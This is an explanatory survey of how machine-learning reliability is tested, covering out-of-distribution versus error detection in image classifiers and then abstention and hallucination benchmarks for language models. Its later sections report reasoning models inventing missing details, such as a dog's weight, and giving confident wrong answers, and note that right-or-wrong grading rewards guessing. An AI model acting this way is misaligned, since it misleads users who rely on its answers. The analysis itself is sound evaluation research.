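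Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well after the shift. According to Stanford HAI, they found that many image datasets in WILDS and in DomainBed, another collection of tests on unseen sources, show accuracy on the line and are therefore misspecified. They also found spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a dataset of two million comments from news sites. They advise researchers to prefer benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line, and not to average results over datasets, because an average can hide a dataset on which a method fails.

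The two findings are compatible. Accuracy on the line is a useful guide when the cues that helped in training still help after the shift, as they seem to have done in ImageNet-V2. The criticism applies when someone wants to know what a model will do once a cue stops working, which a benchmark can show only if the cue stops working in its test data. The absence of a line does not by itself make a benchmark good, because noisy results could also hide a line. On the WILDS tissue slides, accuracy at the test hospital varied by several points between training runs of the same model. To test for spurious cues, a builder therefore has to identify a particular cue, such as the chest tube, and collect cases in which it points to the wrong answer.

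## Whether detecting unfamiliar inputs detects failures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks score a system on how well it flags unfamiliar inputs, but users mostly need it to flag wrong answers. The table compares these two standards for a classifier of dogs, frogs and birds, using a benchmark that counts blurred photographs as unfamiliar.

| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A sharp dog labelled "dog". Accept by both standards. | A sharp dog labelled "frog". OOD benchmark: accept. User: flag. |
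| Unfamiliar input | A blurred dog labelled "dog". OOD benchmark: flag. User: accept. | A raccoon labelled "dog". Flag by both standards. |

Suppose a test has 800 familiar photographs, of which the classifier mislabels 40, and 200 unfamiliar ones, of which it mislabels 80. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags the 200 unfamiliar photographs and nothing else, so its AUROC is 100%. But it catches only 80 of the 120 errors, and it withholds 120 correct labels.

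OpenOOD's standard tests avoid one of these conflicts because their unfamiliar images all show unknown classes, so any label the classifier gives them is wrong. But a detector still scores better on these tests if it gives high confidence to the dog labelled "frog".

### How FD-Shifts scores errors

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to test whether detectors catch a classifier's errors, and they used it for their large comparison of confidence scores. They identified three pitfalls in earlier work and derived a requirement from each.

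| Pitfall | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Four research fields pursue the same goal with different measures, so their methods rarely compete | Use one measure that works for any confidence score and includes its effect on the classifier |
| Most tests use ordinary test data or new classes and leave out other causes of error | Test on a varied set of realistic shifts |
| OOD benchmarks score a detector against an "outlier" label that ignores what the classifier answered | If the aim is to catch a classifier's errors, score against those errors |

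According to Jaeger and colleagues, nobody had previously compared three very similar methods, because of the first pitfall. ConfidNet trains an extra part of the network to estimate the probability of the correct class. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an option to abstain, and a method by DeVries and Taylor learns a confidence score during training.

FD-Shifts covers six training sets: wildlife photographs, tissue slides, the two CIFAR sets, house numbers and BREEDS, which groups ImageNet classes into broader categories. Some of its tests use new cameras, a new hospital or new varieties of a known class, such as a kind of ape missing from the training data. Others apply the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to CIFAR images. It also tests unknown classes, which come either from another dataset or from the 40% of classes held out in two of the training sets.

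For the tests with unknown classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the classifier had mislabelled. Rewarding a detector for accepting those images would be wrong, and penalising it would mix errors on familiar classes into a test meant for unknown ones.

They compared the plain softmax score with the three trained methods, the maximum logit, and several scores based on dropout, which were computed by running the network 50 times with random parts switched off. They also included the Mahalanobis distance, a leading OOD method at the time, which measures how far the network's activations for an image lie from those of each known class. The main measure was AURC, which depends on both the classifier's errors and how well the score ranks them. This table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for two scores computed with a vision transformer. Lower is better.

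| Training data | Test | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | Ordinary test images | 86.1 | 188 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras | 70.6 | 170 |
| Wildlife photographs | Unknown species | 267 | 360 |
| Tissue slides | New hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unknown classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
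| House numbers | Unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 52.7 | 48.8 |

None of the published methods beat the softmax baselines across all the tests. Either the plain softmax score or its average over the dropout runs was best, or close to it, on ordinary test images and on every shift except unknown classes. The OOD methods did best on far-OOD classes. Their results on closely related classes were mixed. The Mahalanobis distance beat softmax at telling the two CIFAR sets apart but did much worse on unknown animal species.

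The results for ConfidNet show why the measure has to include the classifier's accuracy. Its developers had reported that it had a better AUROC for catching errors than the dropout version of softmax on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so there were fewer errors to catch. By AURC, the dropout version was slightly better on CIFAR-10 (5.23 against 5.32) and clearly better on CIFAR-100 (67.0 against 72.7).

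### Whether softmax is still the best choice

The main result of FD-Shifts depends on AURC, which Traub and colleagues later showed can give too much weight to a few confident errors. FD-Shifts also predates or leaves out many OOD methods, including KNN and ASH. Its exact ranking of methods is therefore less certain than its broad finding that OOD methods lose their advantage when most errors come from known classes.

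Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested this finding with more methods, using both AURC and AUGRC, Traub and colleagues' replacement for it. They used CLIP to measure how far each unknown dataset was from the training images, and grouped the datasets into near, middle and far. For each setting, they reported the group of scores that a statistical test could not tell apart from the best one.

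Simple scores based on class probabilities again did best at catching misclassified images, with both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For detecting unknown classes, the best score depended on the type of network. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD images, while scores based on distances between activations did relatively better as the images became less familiar. With transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measured how much of an image's activations a simplified model of the training data could not reproduce.

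Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which detectors would suit a new network without showing it any unknown images. They measured how tightly each class's training images cluster inside the network and how well those clusters line up with the classifier's weights. A model trained on one network design used these measurements to shortlist detectors for another. The average gap to the best available detector was 55–80% smaller for the best detector on the shortlist than for the strongest fixed choice. This comparison favours the shortlist because a developer would still have to work out which detector on it is best.

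Results on medical images are similar. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one medical benchmark in which no score beat softmax across all sources of failure, and another, OpenMIBOOD, in which scores based on activations were best at detecting unfamiliar images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still describes softmax as a strong baseline for catching misclassifications. A developer worried mainly about errors on known classes should therefore start with softmax, while one who expects many unknown classes has good reason to test other scores too.

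### What a perfect OOD detector misses

FD-Shifts compared detectors that make mistakes. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, asked how many errors would get through even if OOD detection were perfect. Their subject was runtime monitors, components that check a network's outputs while it is in use and discard unsafe ones. They defined the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right:

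$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$. An ideal monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others, whether or not the input resembles the training data.

Guérin and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or images of house numbers. They paired each training set with nine sets of unfamiliar images: three with new classes, three with changes such as blur or extra brightness, and three with adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to cause errors. With two network designs, this gave 54 tests. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those.

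On the tests with new classes, this perfect detector never rejected a correct answer, but it caught less than 93% of the errors in the median case. On altered and adversarial images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

The share of errors that it misses depends on how common unknown classes are. If a share $\pi$ of inputs comes from unknown classes, and the classifier mislabels a share $\varepsilon$ of the rest, a perfect OOD detector catches

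$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon}$$

of the errors. With an error rate of 5% on known classes, this is 95% if half the inputs are unknown, but only 17% if 1% are. A test set with many unknown images therefore makes OOD detection look much more useful than it would be where unknown classes are rare.

Altered images also make it unclear where "unfamiliar" begins. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. The network still labeled most images correctly after the first step, so a benchmark that counted those images as unfamiliar would mainly reward a detector for rejecting correct answers.

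Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors twice, first on detecting unfamiliar inputs and then on detecting errors, and got different results. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, flags an image if its internal activations fall outside the range seen in training. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images. Catching the most errors does not make it the best monitor, since one that flagged every input would catch every error. But a developer who needed to miss as few errors as possible could have overlooked it by relying on the scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

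Each monitor that needed a threshold used the one that best balanced precision and recall on the test. A developer would not know this threshold in advance, so the results compare the monitors at their best thresholds and do not show how they would perform with thresholds chosen beforehand.

The difference in aim also affects how developers should build a monitor. Developers usually treat all the training images as examples of safe inputs, but one of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Removing misclassified images takes almost no extra work. When Guérin and colleagues did this before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors it caught rose slightly, from 75% to 77%, and its precision stayed at 68%.

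Later work on monitoring has adopted this standard. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based aircraft landing, widens a model's scope to all inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. This definition suits tasks such as estimating a position, where an answer can be slightly wrong and still safe.

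### Whether a classifier can recognise what it was never taught

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most OOD detectors cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because they rely on a classifier trained only to tell known classes apart. This criticism differs from that of Guérin and colleagues, who argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal for a monitor.

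Some detectors measure how far an input's features, the activations inside the network, lie from those of the training images. Others measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to choose. Neither measurement establishes whether an input comes from a different source than the training images, because an input from a new source can have familiar features and the classifier can be uncertain about an input from the original source.

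A small experiment shows how features fail. Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy on those three classes. They then showed it dogs and computed the Mahalanobis score:

$$s(x) = -\min_{c}\,\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, $\mu_c$ is their average for known class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary within the classes. A low score means the image lies far from every known class. The score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats because the network did not need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog to tell cats from airplanes and trucks.

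To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on examples of both known and unknown images, an advantage no real detector has. When tested on the activations of four ImageNet networks, even the oracle could not clearly separate the known images from the harder unknown ones. Li and colleagues call one minus the oracle's AUROC an irreducible error. The term is slightly too strong, because a more complex classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot.

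A second test kept the Mahalanobis distance but restricted it to the features that best separated the known images from one unknown set. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. However, the best features for one unknown set often made the detector worse on another, and a developer does not know which unknown inputs will arrive.

Larger models reduce the problem slowly. With the largest model tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on a hard set of unknown ImageNet images was still over 5%. A detector could in principle reach an AUROC close to 95%, well above what existing detectors achieved. At this scale, the main difficulty seems to be choosing the right features without having seen the unknown images.

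Scores based on uncertainty fail in other ways. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a good classifier should be uncertain about the label. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of unknown classes, the scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, which the networks labelled about as confidently as ordinary images. A threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted more than 60% of unknown ones, averaged over 14 networks and several test sets.

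Uncertainty about a label is still useful for catching errors. If a photograph shows both a dog and a frog, the predicted label is more likely than usual to be wrong, so a low confidence score is appropriate. This probably explains part of softmax's success in FD-Shifts. A score that is low for both ambiguous and unfamiliar images is a poor OOD detector, but it can detect errors on known classes well.

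One of Li and colleagues' language tests illustrates the same difference. They took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and gave it sentences from a second collection, SNLI. More than 95% of the new examples passed the checks based on uncertainty scores, which counts as a failure of OOD detection. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model could have judged many of those examples correctly, and the 95% figure does not measure how many it got wrong.

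### Why common remedies fall short

Li and colleagues tested several ways to repair the detectors. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier to make low-confidence predictions on outliers improved detection on most sets of new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than ten points. The classifier had learned to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images, including some it should have been able to label.

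Another remedy is to add a class called "unknown". In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. An extra class works only if the developer can predict roughly what the unknown inputs will look like.

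Collecting more data from known classes doesn't necessarily help ensembles and similar methods detect unfamiliar inputs. These methods measure how much plausible versions of a model disagree, and more training data makes those versions agree, but it doesn't change how likely inputs from unknown classes are to appear. In a small experiment, detection of unfamiliar images got worse as the training set grew.

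A generative model, which estimates how likely each input is under the training distribution, seems better suited to the task. But a detector needs to know how much more likely an input is under the unknown source than under the known one:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unknown})}{p(x \mid \text{known})}$$

A generative model of the training data gives only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how likely an input is among known data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with known numbers centred on 0 and unknown numbers centred on 2. A model correctly centred on 0 gives unusually negative known numbers a low likelihood, which makes them look unknown. A model centred far below 0 fits the known data very poorly but ranks the two groups better, because it gives larger numbers lower likelihoods and the unknown numbers tend to be larger.

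They conclude that developers should first decide whether they want a system to handle an altered input or flag it. For detection, they call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Such an estimate still requires an assumption about the other distribution, and the extra class failed because of its assumption.

### The case for keeping OOD tests

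For semantic shift, the two standards give the same result on every unfamiliar input, because flagging an input from an unknown class, such as a raccoon, always prevents an error. Guérin and colleagues accept this point. Their criticism of OOD benchmarks is therefore much weaker for unknown classes than for altered images, although flagging unknown classes still doesn't catch errors on known ones.

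Labels that record errors also have the drawback of depending on the classifier. If one classifier makes 50 errors and another makes 500, detecting the first one's errors is a different test from detecting the second's. Retraining a classifier changes its errors too. A label such as "raccoon, unknown class" stays valid for every classifier with the same list of classes, so researchers can check an image by hand once and use its label for years.

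In some tasks, the goal is to find unfamiliar inputs. A laboratory may look for specimens of a new species, and a factory with no classifier may look for unusual products. Jaeger and colleagues accept an outlier label for such anomaly detection because there are no classification errors to score.

Researchers can use both labels. Guérin and colleagues point out that most OOD test sets already include what testers need to record errors too. Reporting both results would show whether a detector reacts to unfamiliarity, likely errors or both. It would also expose a method that detects new classes well but rejects every blurred dog.

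### Detecting only the shifts that affect a model

Some recent methods try to build the difference between harmless and harmful changes into the detector. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, measure whether the inputs have shifted in a direction to which the model is sensitive. Let $f(x)$ be one of the model's outputs, such as the probability of its chosen class, and let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions of inputs in training and in use. Their measure equals

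$$S_f(p,q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\nabla f(x)^{\top}\,\nabla \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

The first gradient gives the direction in which the output changes fastest, and the second points towards inputs that have become more common. If the two are at right angles, their dot product is zero, so the shift does not count, however large it is.

Nobody knows $q$ in practice, so the method computes the same quantity another way. For each input, it calculates

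$$\Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x)^{\top}\,\nabla f(x)$$

where $\Delta f$ measures how the model's output curves around $x$. A diffusion model, a type of generative model, supplies an estimate of $\nabla \log p$. The expression averages zero over the training distribution. Because the estimate is imperfect, the method also subtracts the average for held-out training data. A large positive or negative result is then a warning, and in an image the method can show which pixels contributed most.

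Kozyra and Reinert ran a controlled experiment on a model that was most sensitive to the difference between two input numbers. When they shifted the data in various directions, the model's error and the TASTE measure both peaked when one number rose and the other fell. A score based only on how unusual the inputs were stayed almost the same in every direction. On image benchmarks, TASTE's advantage over other methods depended on the kind of shift.

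A model's sensitivity to a change does not always indicate how harmful the change is, so TASTE is better suited to finding changes that disturb a model than differences the model has not learned to detect. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the network had not learned the features that separate dogs from cats. Replacing cats with dogs might therefore change its inputs mainly in directions to which it is insensitive, and TASTE could give little warning even though the network would mislabel every dog.

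Researchers have raised the same concern about models for tabular data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a whole batch of inputs at once for harmful shift, and notes that some standard tests react to changes in the features that may not affect the labels.

### One score for clean, altered and unknown images

*A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) scores a classifier's predictions and rejections together, as the OSCR curve does, but on five kinds of image: clean images, corrupted images, adversarial images, images of unknown classes, and unrecognisable patterns such as noise.

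The tester sets one threshold so that the system accepts 95% of the clean images it labels correctly, then keeps that threshold for everything else. The detection accuracy rate (DAR), adapted from an error measure by Zhu and colleagues, is

$$\text{DAR} = \frac{\text{accepted with the right label} + \text{rejected with a wrong label}}{\text{all images}}$$

This matches the user's standard in all four cells of the opening table.

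Spratling used the measure to compare ways of training a small network on CIFAR-10, with softmax as the confidence score. Among these methods, adversarial training uses images altered to cause errors, PixMix mixes patterned pictures into the training photographs, and RegMixup adds blends of pairs of photographs.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Unknown classes | Unrecognisable | Average |
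|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.2% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 74.6% | 62.6% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.3% | 68.6% | 49.8% | 13.3% | 59.5% |
| PixMix | 92.9% | 85.4% | 5.6% | 88.0% | 99.7% | 74.3% |
| RegMixup | 93.3% | 82.2% | 14.8% | 69.4% | 90.0% | 69.9% |

Adversarial training helped greatly against the attacks it was designed for but made the network much worse at rejecting unknown classes and noise. A benchmark that tested only attacks would not have shown this decline. PixMix had the best average but almost no protection against attacks.

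Performance also looks worse at a single threshold than when measured by AUROC. The standard network had AUROCs of 89% to 96% on the three sets of unknown classes, but it rejected only 75% of those images at a threshold set to accept 95% of correctly labelled clean images. When Spratling raised that acceptance rate to 99%, the network rejected 39% of the unknown images.

DAR gives equal credit for a correct answer and a rejected error, although a user who receives no answer may have to do the work by hand. A classifier that was wrong half the time and rejected all its errors would score 100%, so accuracy and coverage are still worth reporting alongside DAR.

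The average also depends on which kinds of image the benchmark includes. RegMixup beats standard training by seven points across all five kinds, but standard training is slightly better, 82.9% to 81.6%, when only clean, corrupted and unknown-class images are counted. A developer who does not expect attacks or noise would therefore choose standard training.

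## How language models are tested on declining to answer

If an image classifier can only answer "dog", "frog" or "bird", a benchmark builder can easily find a picture from an unknown class, for which every label is wrong. Open-ended text has no direct counterpart to an unknown class, because a language model can output any text, including the right answer to a question and "I don't know". Builders also cannot easily keep a class of questions out of training, because the training text covers much of the public web and developers rarely publish that text.

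Tests of language models check whether a definite answer is justified. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, so the model should ask for it. Other questions have an answer that a particular model cannot produce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

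Some tests use questions that nobody can answer. Builders can write and check these in advance because they are unanswerable for every model. Other tests cover facts that some models can supply and others can't, so builders ask difficult factual questions and compare how often a model answers wrongly with how often it declines.

Some tests treat an unknown answer and a gap in the model's knowledge as the same case. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), for example, accept either as a reason to abstain. That is enough for counting abstentions, but a developer needs the distinction because more training data might supply a missing birthday, but not the weight of a stranger's dog.

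### How AbstentionBench works

AbstentionBench mainly covers questions that nobody can answer as asked. Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 existing datasets on abstention and kept 17. They made three more, for a total of 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. They group the questions into six scenarios, which can overlap. In this table, only the dog example comes from their paper.

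| Scenario | Why a definite answer is not justified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No agreed answer exists, and more detail would not help | What was the first word anyone ever spoke? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did France move its capital to Lyon? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the training data ended | Who won the most recent election? |
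| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | Is jazz better than opera? |
| Underspecified context | The situation described lacks a necessary detail | How much prednisone should the dog get? |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user wants | How far is Springfield? |

The stale questions are a partial exception, because anyone with access to current news could answer them. The underspecified context scenario has by far the most material. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a new training method, counts thirteen parts of the benchmark in that scenario. An average over all the datasets therefore depends heavily on how a model handles missing details.

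The three new datasets come from GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU, which are well-known tests of mathematics and science. Kirichenko and colleagues picked problems that give information before the final question, then made a copy of each with only the question left. For example, "Maria buys 4 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5. How many eggs are left?" would become "How many eggs are left?"

This method takes little effort, and it pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable one on the same subject. A model that declines everything about eggs would do badly on the answerable question. But few people would send a model a question with all of its context missing. A real request more often omits one detail, as the dog owner's does. *EARS* (2026), a paper on abstention in multi-agent systems, raises a similar objection to artificially altered questions and adds that they may not cover the limits of a particular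 system, such as a tool it lacks.

Kirichenko and colleagues use another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to read each question and response and judge whether the response is an abstention. A response counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, points out a problem with the question or answers only part of it. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the tested model declines. Precision is the share of declined questions that were unanswerable.

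### What AbstentionBench found in 2025

The main comparison covered GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, four Llama models from Meta, Qwen 2.5 32B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. Recall ranged from close to perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient details. No model was best on every dataset.

Larger Llama models were hardly better at declining, with average recall barely changing between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Accuracy did not reliably predict how well a model declined either. Models with higher accuracy declined more of the unanswerable questions among the shortened GSM8K problems but fewer of the questions whose answers had changed since training.

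Kirichenko and colleagues then looked at how training affects abstention by comparing versions of Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example responses and on human preferences generally raised recall, but recall fell sharply on questions with underspecified context. Recall also fell after the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct.

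That last result led them to study reasoning models, which produce a long series of intermediate steps before the final answer. They compared two of these with the ordinary models each was built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most.

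To test whether longer reasoning was the cause, the researchers capped s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments). More reasoning raised accuracy on four datasets but generally did not improve abstention, and on unanswerable maths problems it made abstention worse. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend, while results for o1 were mixed.

The model often expressed doubt in its intermediate steps but not in its final answer. In other cases, it invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. For example, it might make up details about a dog and give the owner an exact dose based on them.

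### Whether the drop after reasoning training still holds

The 24% figure is an average over two pairs of models, all four of which are now old. Developers made both reasoning models by adapting ordinary models, so the figure may not apply to systems built for reasoning from the start.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the direction of the result but not its size. It compares reasoning models with ordinary versions in six pairs. The ordinary models did better at declining unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones, though four of the pairs account for most of this difference. The reasoning models tended to do worse at declining, and the gap between their two scores was larger. This gap can also widen when a model solves more answerable questions, so its size does not measure a loss of abstention.

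The reasoning models also wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, which suggests they kept working on problems with no solution. According to the paper's title, rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention. The harm may therefore come from what developers reward rather than from reasoning itself.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures a detection rate, the share of responses that identify the missing condition, and an abstention rate, the share that decline to answer. A model asked for a dog's drug dose might note that the dog's weight is missing and then give a dose for an "average" dog. That response would count toward the detection rate but not the abstention rate, which would show a developer that the model noticed the problem but failed to act on it.

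This evidence does not establish how the leading commercial models of 2026 would score on AbstentionBench. Newer evidence on those models comes from tests of factual knowledge, whose results depend on how the tester scores a guess.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible but false statement from a language model. They argue that some hallucinations are to be expected after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they predict that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

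Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 attempts, scores higher on average than abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when uncertain.

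Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target $t$ in their instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns zero. Answering then pays only if its expected score is positive:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. The term $pt$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

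$$p > t$$

The best strategy is therefore to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds the target. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Target $t$ | Penalty for an error | 60% chance of being right | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
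| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer if the target is 0.75 and decline if it is 0.9. The target can reflect real costs. In the earlier example of a $5 check and a $50 error, accepting a right answer unchecked saves $5, and accepting a wrong one loses a net $45. That loss is nine times the saving, which corresponds to a target of 0.9.

The rule helps only if the model's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 95%. At a target of 0.9, it would answer and lose an average of two points per answer. The rule is a useful test because overconfident models lose points.

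The rule is less suited to questions that nobody can answer. It gives zero points both for saying "I don't know" and for asking for the dog's weight, although only asking helps the owner.

### How far testers have adopted the idea

Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks are scored, because they think a few separate hallucination tests cannot outweigh many tests that reward guessing. The results for Tülu 3 fit their argument, since the model abstained less often after training that rewarded verifiably correct answers, but they do not test the proposal directly. A direct test would give one model the same questions under several stated confidence targets and check whether it declines more often as the target rises.

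Some testers now subtract points for errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025, two months after Kalai and colleagues' paper. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the company's paper on the test, makes much the same case as theirs, blaming the major tests for giving developers a reason to make models attempt every question. The test subtracts one point per error, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5.

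Model evaluations still only partly account for declining to answer. In the overall index of model ability described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, avoiding hallucinations on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 5%, and accuracy on the same questions has a weight of 10%. Another test in the index, HLE-Diamond, requires models to state their confidence in each answer to difficult academic questions, but the score counts only whether the answer is right.

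### How AA-Omniscience works

The original AA-Omniscience test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from reliable source texts, and people reviewed them (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The questions have definite answers, so a model that abstains either could not supply a fact or was not confident enough to try.

The main score, now called the Net Score, runs from −100 to 100:

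$$\text{Net Score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A score of zero means that the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate leaves out the right answers:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one.

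At the benchmark's launch, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest Net Score, only slightly above zero. All but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate models, but their hallucination rates were more than three times that of the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku. Larger models tended to have higher accuracy but not always a higher Net Score, which is consistent with AbstentionBench's finding that increasing model size did little to improve abstention.

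Scores then rose quickly. Artificial Analysis later listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 44 on the original questions. Better recall of facts explains part of this increase. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the seven-point lead of Claude Fable 5, the top model in June, mainly to higher accuracy.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or faulty questions, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

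Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a Net Score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The company again published some of the questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points, so developers do not seem to have gained an advantage from the published questions so far.

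### An accurate model with a high hallucination rate

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 68%. Since its Net Score is 46, it must have given wrong answers to about 22% of the questions. The remaining 10% are abstentions and partly right answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore about

$$\frac{22}{22 + 10} \approx 69\%$$

The model gave wrong answers to about 22 in every 100 questions, so this rate does not mean that most of its answers were false. The rate is high because it leaves out the questions the model answered correctly, which were the majority, and the model seldom declined to answer the rest.

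Suppose a weaker model gets 30% of the questions right, gets 35% wrong and declines the other 35%. Its hallucination rate is 50%, well below Fable 5.1's, even though it gives more than one and a half times as many wrong answers.

The rate can even rise when a model improves. If a model answers 680 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 220 wrong and declines 100, its rate is 220 out of 320, or 68.8%. If an update lets it answer ten of the declined questions correctly and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 220 out of 310, or 71.0%. The weights in the company's overall index do not fully correct for this, as the model's combined contribution from accuracy and hallucinations would fall slightly, from 8.36 points to 8.35.

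On the original questions, a small change in errors can look large. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the accuracy and hallucination rates of Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, from which each model's share of wrong answers can be calculated.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 22.0% | 23.8% |
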